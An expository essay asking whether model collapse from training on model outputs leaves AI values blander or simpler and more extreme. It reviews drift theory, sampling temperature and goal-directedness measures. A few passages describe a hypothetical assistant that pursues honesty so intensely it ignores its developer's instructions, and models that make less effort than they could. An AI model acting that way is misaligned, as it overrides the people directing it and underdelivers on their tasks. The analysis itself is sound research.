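# Whether losing rare behaviour over model generations makes AI values simpler and more extreme, or only blander

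## How training on model outputs removes rare behaviour

Developers now train many language models partly on text that earlier language models wrote. Suppose that 2% of human texts about lying argue that it is wrong even when it would save a life, and that this view disappears after several rounds of such training. Would the last model's values be blander than the first's, or simpler and more extreme?

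### A model as a distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It builds an answer by drawing one token after another, so each prompt gives a probability distribution over whole answers. For example, a model asked whether one may lie to save a life might answer "yes" 70% of the time, "it depends" 28% and "never" 2%. The tail of this distribution is the low-probability part, here the 2%. The mode is the most likely answer, "yes". The answers have a mean only if they are placed on a numerical scale. If "yes" scores 10, "it depends" 5 and "never" 0, the mean is 8.4, which is not the score of any of the three answers. Drifting towards the mode is therefore different from drifting towards the mean.

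Output entropy measures how varied the answers are. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all answers, where p is the probability of each, and it is zero when the model always gives the same answer. In the example, entropy is 0.99 bits, and it falls to 0.86 bits without the 2%.

Whoever draws answers from a model can also set a sampling temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three answers in the example get 86%, 14% and 0.07%, so a view that took up one answer in fifty now takes up about one in 1,400. (Real systems apply the temperature to each token and not to whole answers, so the figures for a long answer would differ.)

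### One generation

A generation is one round in which developers train a model wholly or partly on data that an earlier model produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) gives the standard account of what happens over many generations. In the simplest case, developers draw a finite sample from the current model, fit a new model to that sample instead of the old training data, then repeat the process with the new model. Shumailov and colleagues call the resulting decay model collapse. Early on, the models lose information about the tails of the original distribution, and later they converge on a distribution that has little in common with the original and often much less variance.

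They trace the decay to three kinds of error, of which finite sampling is the main one. A sample of 100 answers will contain, on average, two that defend the 2% view, but the chance that it contains none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A new model that copies the frequencies in such a sample gives the view a probability of zero, and no later sample can bring it back. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a die that is rolled ten times without showing a 2. If someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Which views are at risk depends on how much data each generation draws. Among 10,000 answers, the 2% view is practically certain to appear, but a view that only one text in 10,000 defends still goes missing about 37% of the time.

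Limited model capacity is another source of error. If opinion falls into two separate camps and the model can represent only a single bell curve, it will assign much of its probability to views between them, and more data will not help. The remaining source is the training procedure, which is biased toward some patterns and can miss others that the sample contains and the network could have represented. These errors can compound over generations, though a more expressive model sometimes offsets sampling noise.

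Neural networks give a little probability to text they have never seen, so a view's probability seldom drops to exactly zero, but text that nobody would write also gets some probability. Both effects matter in an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles to make a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. They compared the outputs using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model. Later generations wrote more and more text that was highly probable under the first model, and less that was improbable. They also began to write sequences that the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list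 of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

The models generated their text by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step instead of sampling at random. This favoured likely text from the start, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of beam search from the effect of chance in sampling.

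*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats generation settings that favour likely tokens as a separate cause of lost rare behaviour, and distinguishes between cutting off the tail of a distribution and narrowing it. Two common settings cut it off. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p. A finite sample has much the same effect. In many natural datasets the frequency of the i-th most common item is roughly proportional to i^(−β), so a sample of N items reaches down to about rank N^(1/β). If β is 1.5, a sample a hundred times larger reaches only about 22 times deeper into the tail. Lowering the temperature T narrows the tail by changing the exponent from β to β/T, which makes rare items rarer without eliminating them. In the simplified models that Dohmatob and colleagues analyse,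 every generation adds another term to the error. They also observed a loss of rare skills. A small network trained on machine-made data to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers failed to learn some divisors that the same kind of network learned from clean data.

### Replacing data and adding to it

The loop described so far discards the old data at each step, but in practice the internet remains available after a model is trained. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping the old data. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model's output either replaced the previous data or was added to them. With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation, faster at a temperature of 0.3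 than at 1.0. When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset does not explain the difference, since models trained on an equally large but wholly synthetic set still got worse, though more slowly.

For linear regression the team could work out the reason exactly. Let σ² be the noise in the data, d the number of input variables and N the number of data points that each generation adds. When data are replaced, the expected test error after n generations is

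σ²d / (N − d − 1) × n,

and it grows without limit. When data accumulate, the factor n gives way to the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise enters the squared error with a weight of 1/i². After ten generations the two factors stand at 10 and 1.55.

Accumulation keeps the 2% view in the data, because the original texts remain in the pool, but the view's share can still shrink. If 100 original texts contain two that defend the view, and nine later batches of 100 happen to contain none, its share falls to 0.2%. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their test with models that generate pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decay without stopping it. The later models still varied the main features, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The language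 experiments could hardly have shown this kind of loss, because they tracked average error on a narrow set of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### What counts as collapse

Whether accumulation "avoids" collapse depends partly on what "collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on the subject and identifies eight definitions. Three require the average error on real data to rise: by any amount, catastrophically, or without bound. One concerns how much additional data improves performance. The other four describe changes in the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks to nothing, whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together, the tail disappears, or the models start producing things with no counterpart in the real data.

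Researchers who define collapse differently have drawn opposite conclusions from the same result. One group trained an image generator on a growing share of its own output and saw its error double by the fifth generation and then level off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examine a proof by Shumailov's group about a bell curve that is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. The curve keeps narrowing, as expected, but its distance from the original grows without limit because its centre drifts, not because it narrows.

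Later work has not settled how to define collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that there is still no general definition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds a new one, under which a line of models collapses if the probability that its parameters end up some fixed distance from the true ones approaches one. The paper justifies this definition on the grounds that developers train one line of models, so an average over many hypothetical lines is of little use to them.

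The definition of model collapse that matters for a rare moral view is tail loss, the disappearance of the distribution's tail. Tail loss can occur with little change in a model's average error, since a model that loses a view it gave in 2% of cases still answers as before in the other 98%. Descriptions of the end state also differ. Dohmatob and colleagues summarise the Shumailov group's work as showing "complete reversion to the mean", whereas Shumailov and colleagues write of convergence to "a point estimate with very small variance". The second phrase doesn't specify where the point lies, and in the simplest mathematical case its location is random.

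### How much to expect in practice

New models now have plenty of machine-written text to learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages, corrected for AI detectors' errors, and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It is lowest, at 11.6%, on the sites that other sites link to most, and highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected ones. The share in training data may differ, because developers filter what they collect, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already hold large collections from before machine-written text became common.

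Developers also make synthetic training text on purpose, so far without disaster. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on various mixtures. Web pages rephrased by a model did no visible harm, and mixtures with about 30% of such text often worked best. Textbooks written from scratch by a model were worse, with losses resembling those predicted in the collapse literature. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers from the company PleIAs and several universities trained small models entirely on synthetic text. All the factual material started from passages in a fixed set of some 58,000 articles, mostly from Wikipedia, and the models performed nearly as well as rivals of similar size. The researchers still ran into the narrowing problem when they prompted one large model for questions.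 It kept to a small range of phrasings and formats, so they had to force variety by sampling each question's type, style and difficulty separately.

Neither project provides much evidence about what happens to rare views over many generations. Kang's team studied a single round and judged it mainly by average loss, the measure least sensitive to a missing 2%.

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, studied a more realistic case, in which many models learn from one another. They had eight open models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, write into a common pool and retrained all of them on it for five generations. None of the models began to repeat itself, but they converged on an unusual style rather than average prose. An outside model found their text harder and harder to predict, and common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211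 to 78 per thousand. When human text filled a quarter or half of the pool, the models drifted in the same direction but more slowly. Theoretical work by Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, similarly finds that learning from one another reduces the differences between models, although a network of them can settle into a stable state if synthetic data has a small enough weight.

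Total collapse looks remote. In the simplest mathematical setting, the expected number of generations until only one output is left is proportional to the size of each sample times the entropy of the original distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that at the scale of the web, reaching that point would take trillions of models. But rare outputs disappear long before then. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some real tail data to be lost, but consider it unclear how much and how fast. The newer experiments give no reason to revise that forecast, and none of them measured rare moral views.

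### Two expectations

If a line of models loses its rare views, its values might become average and bland. Alternatively, the rare views might have been exceptions that constrained broad principles, and losing them would leave a few simple principles that the model pursues without limit. This second outcome would resemble what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones.

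## What "simple", "extreme" and "bland" mean for an AI's values

The words in both expectations have several meanings. One model might condemn every lie, another might give the same moderate verdict on lying in 999 answers out of 1,000, and a third might abandon a user's task to avoid leaving a small false impression. People could call any of them extreme about honesty, but evidence for one kind of extremity is not evidence for the others.

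### Four senses of "extreme"

A position can be extreme because few people hold it. A model that adopts the 2% view and condemns even a life-saving lie takes an extreme position. Which positions count as extreme depends on the population. For example, most people today accept lending at interest, which medieval church authorities condemned. Tail loss on its own makes a model less extreme in this sense, because the views that disappear are the rare ones.

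A model's answers can be extreme because it is nearly certain to give them. A model that approves of lying to save a life in 99.9% of its answers has almost no variety left on that question, even though most people would agree with it.

An agent can also be extreme in its goal intensity, which is how much effort it will make, and how much else it will sacrifice, to get more of what it values. An assistant with a mild preference for honesty admits a mistake when a user asks about it. An assistant with an intense preference might interrupt urgent work, offend the user and ignore its developer's instructions to correct a trivial error. Its position is common, since nearly everyone approves of honesty, but few people would sacrifice so much for it. Conversely, a chatbot that declares all lying wrong, then drops the view at a user's first objection, holds a rare position with almost no intensity.

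Outcomes can also be extreme. They depend on what a system controls as well as what it values, so moderate values can produce extreme outcomes.

Psychologists draw similar distinctions for people. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of that research, defines an attitude's strength as whatever makes it last and affect thought and behaviour. Extremity is one of several properties that contribute to strength, along with certainty and importance. Researchers have tried to group these properties into a few underlying factors, but no grouping is generally accepted. The review also distinguishes people's reports about their attitudes from measures based on their behaviour and knowledge. The two kinds of measure sometimes correlate only weakly, though both can be useful. So a model's own statement of how much it cares about honesty may be a poor guide to what it would give up for honesty.

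### Few outputs or a short rule

A model can be simple in the sense that it has few distinct outputs or in the sense that it follows a short rule. Suppose one model has memorised a "yes" or "no" verdict for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, and no pattern connects the verdicts. It has only two distinct outputs, but describing its values would require listing every verdict. Suppose another model always chooses the option that saves more lives. That rule fits in one sentence, and we can use it to predict how the model would run a hospital, divide a budget or set a speed limit, though these decisions look nothing alike.

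Output entropy does not distinguish the two models. Each model always gives the same answer to a given dilemma, so both have zero entropy on every prompt. If each says "yes" to half of the 1,000 dilemmas, their pooled answers also have the same entropy, one bit. The difference appears only when someone tries to predict each model's answers to new dilemmas from a few considerations.

Measures of vocabulary or repeated phrases are weak evidence of a model's values, because wording and opinions can vary independently. A model can defend a single position on lying in fifty different phrasings, or open every answer with the same stock sentence and then reach different conclusions. So the odd prose style in Liu and Han's experiment doesn't show whether the models' opinions converged.

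Ngo's value systematization is a move towards short rules, and the outcome that worries people involves also pursuing goals intensely. A model crystallizes if a few considerations come to predict its choices across many situations and it pursues them persistently. A short rule is not enough, since a model that always answers "it depends" follows a very short rule without persistently pursuing anything.

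### What makes values bland

Bland values are central, vary little and are weakly held. Regression to the centre, in which a model's values move towards the typical position in the original data, produces only the first of these properties. A model could move to the centre and still defend that position fiercely, like a mediator who accepts only an even split.

"Central" also needs a definition, because the mode, the mean and the middle of the scale all differ in the lying example. People who predict that a model will become bland probably expect it to answer "it depends", but only 28% of answers are "it depends" at the start.

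A bland model and a crystallized one may look alike on any single prompt, because each gives much the same answer every time. They differ in how coherent their answers are across situations and in what they would sacrifice.

### Variety and commitment

A model that answers "it depends" to everything has zero entropy over wordings. Its answer stays the same even if a user argues, pleads or offers a reward, but the model isn't pursuing a goal. If its developer retrains it to choose at random among four evasive phrases, its entropy rises to two bits, and it still has no goal.

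A chess engine can show the opposite combination, with varied behaviour and an extreme goal. Suppose four of its 32 legal moves win equally well, and it picks one of those four at random. The entropy of its choice is two bits, yet it plays only to win and will give up its queen if that helps. If a programmer makes it always take the first of the four in alphabetical order, the entropy falls to zero, but its goal is no more or less extreme than before.

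The same separation appears in an experiment with a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids with varying numbers of walls. An open grid has many equally short routes, so their ideal agent picks at random among the best moves and has entropy above zero even though it never errs. They therefore reported accuracy and entropy separately. On larger grids with more walls, the model's accuracy fell while its entropy rose, probably because it varied its moves when it was less sure of the way.

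Arghal and colleagues also had trouble measuring entropy. Once the model had written out its reasoning, the probability of its chosen action came close to one, even on grids where repeated runs led to different actions, so they counted actions over many runs instead. A study of moral opinions could underestimate uncertainty in the same way if it used the probability of the final "yes" or "no", because the written reasoning would already have mostly determined the answer.

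### Strong preference or little randomness

Economists and AI researchers often describe uncertain choices with the softmax rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(U(a) / T)

Here P(a) is the probability that an agent chooses option a, U(a) is how much it values that option, and T is a temperature that sets how random its choices are. At a very high temperature, the agent chooses every option equally often. As T approaches zero, it always chooses the option it values most, or picks evenly among the top options if several tie. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives this rule from axioms about rational choice and calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, where agents are trained through rewards.

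Suppose an agent values telling the truth one unit more than lying. At T = 1 it tells the truth 73% of the time. Doubling U, which widens the gap to two units, raises this to 88%. Halving T instead has the same effect, because the formula depends only on the ratio U/T. An observer who sees the agent tell the truth 88% of the time therefore cannot know whether it cares more about honesty or has become less random. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that multiplying the values and the temperature by the same factor leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

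Sampling settings create this ambiguity in language models. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model in the running example says "yes" 2.5 times as often as "it depends". If an observer takes T to be 1, the gap in value between the two answers is ln 2.5, or 0.92. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the ratio rises to 6.25 and the apparent gap doubles to 1.83, though the model's weights are unchanged. If developers then train a new model on these sharpened answers, it will show the larger gap at a temperature of 1. An observer can't tell from answer frequencies alone whether the new model has stronger preferences than its predecessor or the same preferences with less noise.

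Cutting off the tail, by contrast, can lower entropy without changing how strongly the agent appears to prefer one remaining option to another. If the 2% who say "never" disappear and the other answers keep their proportions, "yes" rises to 71.4% and "it depends" to 28.6%. Entropy falls, but the ratio is still 2.5, so under the softmax rule the apparent preference between them is unchanged.

Low entropy and strong pursuit are easy to confuse because they go together when the options and their values stay fixed. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that an agent's expected reward rises as its temperature falls. It also shows that a softmax agent is mathematically equivalent to one that accepts an average reward within some margin of the best, and that a lower temperature corresponds to a smaller margin. Randomness in a model's choices might therefore come from mistakes or from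 accepting outcomes that are good enough.

Researchers usually set the missing scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which concerns AI models of people's preferences, requires the weights on different considerations to add up to one. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides on choice models from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, fixes the scale at 1 and warns that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". Such a convention lets researchers estimate a temperature, but it cannot show that one agent cares more than another in absolute terms.

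An observer can learn more from choices between competing values. Suppose a model gains h from telling the truth and loses c for every unit of distress that the truth causes. It will tell the truth half the time when the distress reaches h/c units, which is two units if h = 2 and c = 1. Halving the temperature makes the model switch more abruptly around two units but leaves the point where it is, and doubling both h and c does the same. Doubling h alone moves the point to four units. An observer who varies the distress can therefore learn how much of it the model will accept for the sake of honesty, without knowing the temperature T. Goal intensity concerns sacrifices of this kind, so measuring it this way avoids the ambiguity of any measure based on how often the model gives a single answer.

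*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that when an agent acts over many steps, even an observer who knows the temperature cannot fully determine its reward function from its softmax behaviour. For example, an extra reward for entering a state, cancelled by an equal penalty for leaving it, need not change what the agent does. The softmax rule is also an assumption about the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) notes that preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without some such assumption, and shows that people's response times can take its place. Language models have no obvious equivalent to response times, though the length of their written reasoning might be worth trying.

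### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Measures of goal-directedness relate behaviour to an outcome, which entropy does not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

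To calculate it, a researcher first chooses the decisions to study and an outcome that the system might be pursuing. The researcher then works out how agents with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from random to perfect, assuming as little else about them as possible. For a single decision, these agents follow the softmax rule with different values of β, which is 1/T. The score is the predictive success of the best-fitting agent, minus that of a random guess:

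MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores ln 2, or 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. So does a mouse that always turns left, since it finds the cheese only half the time and the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than chance. It has zero entropy and, as far as cheese is concerned, no goal.

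Because the calculation searches over β, doubling U halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged. Without this search, the mouse that always gets the cheese would appear more goal-directed towards "twice the cheese" than towards cheese. MEG therefore avoids the softmax ambiguity, but it measures only how reliably behaviour tracks a goal, not the absolute strength of a preference. To study goal intensity with MEG, a researcher would have to include what the agent gives up in the candidate goals and find which trade-off rate best predicts the behaviour.

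The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. A chess engine that always plays a winning move scores ln 32, or 3.47, if only one of its 32 possible moves wins. It scores 2.08 if four moves win and 0.69 if sixteen do. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best possible agent's score fell, because success became weaker evidence of purpose. When they also used the calculation to search for the goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares and so seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal than the real one.

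For language models, the measure's most serious limitation is that the score depends on which outcome is chosen. If the outcome is the system's own action, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. The mouse that always turns left is perfectly goal-directed towards turning left, and a model that always answers "it depends" is perfectly goal-directed towards giving that answer. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. They avoid the problem by choosing outcomes beyond the system's own actions, such as where the cheese ends up. They also mention penalising complicated goals, but this would not help with a model that repeats itself, since "say 'it depends'" is a simple goal.

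To calculate MEG, the researcher must also be able to run different behaviours in the system's environment, and the calculation may become unmanageable in large environments. The score applies only to the situations the researcher samples, so a goal that fits well there may fail to predict behaviour elsewhere. A system that reliably avoids the cheese also scores as high as one that reliably finds it, unless the researcher adds a minus sign.

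### Whether a model does its best

A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it makes little effort. MEG does not separate these cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

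GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the same model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, however capable it is.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring their heights with a noisy instrument. The model could repeat each measurement as often as it liked. To estimate R*, they separately had the model measure a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the full task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated careful ones 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16 cm, its score would be 0.5.

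Most models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building. GPT-4o was almost flawless when it only had to build a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide what to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

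Two additional tests come closer to measuring goal intensity. In one, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, and the team recorded whether it started again. In the other, the team counted how many times a model measured a single block, since each further measurement adds less than the last. Both tests ranked the models in roughly the same order as the main score, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. But weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated the same action, which looks like persistence in the measurement count. This flaw matters most for studies of model collapse, because a model that had degenerated over several generations could score well for the same reason.

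The main score is limited to goals that the prompt states, whereas a model whose values had crystallized would presumably pursue goals that no one had just given it. The score also requires tasks that divide neatly into parts, and the study used only one kind of environment. A score of 1 doesn't imply that a model is willing to break rules, since it can measure blocks carefully and still refuse to cheat. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI to use unethical means, but their tasks offered the models no such means.

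An agent can also be drawn to things that serve none of its goals. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key on some of their grids, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of the model's wrong moves on these grids were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that it wanted keys. The team also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and parts of the model's plan, and its moves were broadly consistent with both. Probes may eventually help to tell a goal from a habit, though this study covered a single model on a simple navigation task.

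Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and many matches fit both descriptions equally well. When two agents respond to each other, calculating what each would do if it had a given goal can also become intractable. They conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system but does not establish that the system has a goal. This is a strong objection to claiming that a model has a goal of a certain intensity. It is a weaker objection to comparing an early and a late generation on the same tasks with the same candidate goals, because a large change in the score would still need an explanation.

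### Five systems compared

The table applies each sense separately to five of the systems described here. The model that always says "it depends" is bland. The model that saves as many lives as possible is what people fear from crystallization, but only if it sacrifices everything else to do so.

| System | Rare position | Near-certain answers | High goal intensity | Few distinct outputs | Short rule | Extreme outcomes |
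|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "it depends" | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Chess engine choosing at random among winning moves | No | No | Yes, within the game | No | Yes | No |
| Condemns all lying but gives way at the first objection | Yes | Yes, until challenged | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Memorised list of 1,000 unrelated verdicts | Depends on the verdicts | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends on its use |
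| Saves the most lives at any cost to other values | Yes | Yes, except in ties | Yes | No | Yes | Possible, if it has enough power |

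## When outputs are copied at random, chance decides which values survive

The simplest model of repeated training includes no preference among answers. Each generation draws N answers from the current model at a sampling temperature of 1, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in that sample exactly. Common answers get more copies than rare ones, but only in proportion to how common they already are. This process eventually leaves a single answer to each question, selected by chance, rather than an average of the model's opinions.

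### One random survivor

In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) proves this for a very general class of outputs, including words, numbers and whole curves. If 10% of a model's answers defend some view, then on average 10% of a random sample will defend it too, so the view's expected share in the next generation equals its present share. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A share must also stay between 0 and 1, and by a standard theorem a martingale confined to a fixed range eventually settles. While two or more answers remain, each new sample can change their shares, so the shares can settle only when a single answer has all the probability. If every generation draws the same number of samples, this takes a finite number of generations.

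Let q be the chance that the 10% view ends up as the only one. Its final share is then 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected final share is q. Since the expected share never changes, q must be 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the view disappears. Tail loss is therefore the usual outcome for a rare view, but the few lines of models in which the view takes over keep the average share across all lines at 10%.

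In the lying example, about 70 lines in 100 would end up always answering "yes", 28 always answering "it depends", and two condemning even the lie that saves a life. The average score across all lines would still be 8.4, but no line would end at 8.4. The original distribution determines only how likely each outcome is. Random copying therefore leads lines to different outcomes, whereas regression to the centre would bring them all to roughly the same place.

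### Genetic drift

Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century. In their standard model, the Wright-Fisher model, a population has a fixed number of gene copies, and each copy in the next generation comes from a random parent copy. No variant has an advantage, but chance still changes their frequencies from one generation to the next, which biologists call genetic drift. A variant reaches fixation when it has replaced all the others. Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, explain the odds of fixation by symmetry. Every copy present at the start has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population, so a variant with 10 of the 100 copies has a 10% chance of fixation.

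*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that the match is exact for the simplest kind of language model, which stores how often each word occurs and ignores context. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) reports simulations of 25 lines, each starting with an answer that had a 20% share and drawing 100 samples per generation. In every line, the answer's share went to either 0% or 100%.

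Drift is slow when samples are large. In one generation, the share p of a view changes by a random amount with variance p(1 − p)/N. With 10,000 answers per generation, a 10% view typically moves by 0.3 percentage points in one generation and by about one point over ten. Rarer views disappear sooner. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, show that the chance of a view having vanished by generation t is roughly

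e^(−2c/t),

where c is the number of copies expected in the first sample. A 2% view has 200 copies among 10,000 answers, and it has an even chance of lasting about 580 generations. A view that only one answer in 10,000 expresses will probably be gone within three.

Developers are therefore unlikely to see drift alone eliminate either view on any question where opinion divides 90 to 10. The theorem is still informative about the early generations, because the expected share of a minority view stays the same in every generation.

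### Fifty questions

Suppose a model answers 50 independent questions and gives a minority answer to each of them 10% of the time. If drift continues until only one answer to each question survives, the final model gives the minority answer to five questions on average, and to between three and seven in about 77% of lines. The blandest possible outcome, in which the model agrees with the majority on all 50 questions, has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

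The final model gives one fixed answer to each question, as if the original model had answered each question once at random and those answers had been kept. At the start, two answers to the same question differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). At the end, a model always gives the same answer to a given question, but models from two separate lines differ on 18% of the questions, or nine out of 50. The variation within one model has become variation between lines, so a developer who trains only one line sees the model's answers become uniform but doesn't see that other lines would have settled on different ones.

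The final model is extreme in two of the senses that matter here, since its answers are certain and a few of its positions are rare. But its values don't follow a short rule any more than the memorised list of 1,000 verdicts did, because each minority answer won by a separate accident. Drift also doesn't make the model willing to sacrifice more for any of its values. Random copying on its own can therefore make a model dogmatic and slightly eccentric, but it doesn't crystallize the model's values.

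### Opinions on a scale

The calculation changes a little when answers are numbers. Suppose a model rates how strictly people should avoid lying, and its ratings follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each model generates M ratings, and the next model's ratings follow a bell curve with the mean and variance of that sample.

To calculate the variance, we can average the squared distances between the ratings and their own mean, which involves dividing by M. This gives a slight underestimate, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per generation, so after n generations its expected value is

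σ²(1 − 1/M)ⁿ.

Meanwhile, the centre moves. The mean of M ratings misses the current centre by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by M. These steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²/M × [1 + (1 − 1/M) + (1 − 1/M)² + …] = σ²/M × M = σ².

The final centre therefore has the same variance as a single rating from the original model. Larger samples delay this result but don't change it, because the sample size M cancels out. At every stage, the expected variance of the curve and the variance of its centre add up to σ². With 100 ratings per generation, each of the two makes up half of that total after 69 generations.

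The last model in each line always gives the same rating. If the original ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, these final ratings have the same mean and standard deviation across many lines. One line might end at 4.6 and another at 8.1. A line that has moved away from 5 has no tendency to move back.

Shumailov and colleagues divide by M − 1 instead of M, which removes the underestimate. The expected variance then stays at σ², while the variance of the centre grows by σ²/M each generation. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (2024) restates that the total variance of a rating after n generations, across all possible lines, is therefore roughly σ²(1 + n/M).

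Suresh and colleagues prove that in each individual line the variance still goes to zero and the centre still settles, even though the curve no longer narrows on average. The average stays constant because a few lines become extremely wide. The same thing happens in a gambling game where a stake grows by half or shrinks by half with equal probability. Its expected value never changes, but one gain and one loss together multiply it by 0.75, so after ten gains and ten losses less than 6% remains.

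The expected distance from the original curve grows without limit, but in any single line the distance eventually stops changing. This also reconciles two results that look contradictory. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* reports that the distance kept increasing in simulations of up to 300 generations, while *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that it converges. *Context Collapse* also finds that the curve can be kept from narrowing to a point by increasing the number of samples faster than linearly with the generation number. If generation i draws 100 × i² ratings, for instance, the losses shrink fast enough that their total stays finite.

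Refitting a curve can also produce opinions that nobody held at the start, which copying can't do. If the centre drifts far enough by chance, the last model's rating may lie well outside the original range, which would make it extreme in the literal sense.

### How far trained networks depart from drift

Neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly, so experiments have to test how well drift describes them. Benati and colleagues trained a small network to predict sequences with 30 possible states, then repeatedly retrained it on 100,000 samples of its own output. They ran this procedure 100 times. On average, the network lost its first state after 311 rounds, and the spread of these times closely matched the prediction from sampling noise alone.

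Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found larger departures from drift in both directions. Two kinds of network that generate sequences, one recurrent and one feedforward, gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and within fifteen generations it drew only one kind.

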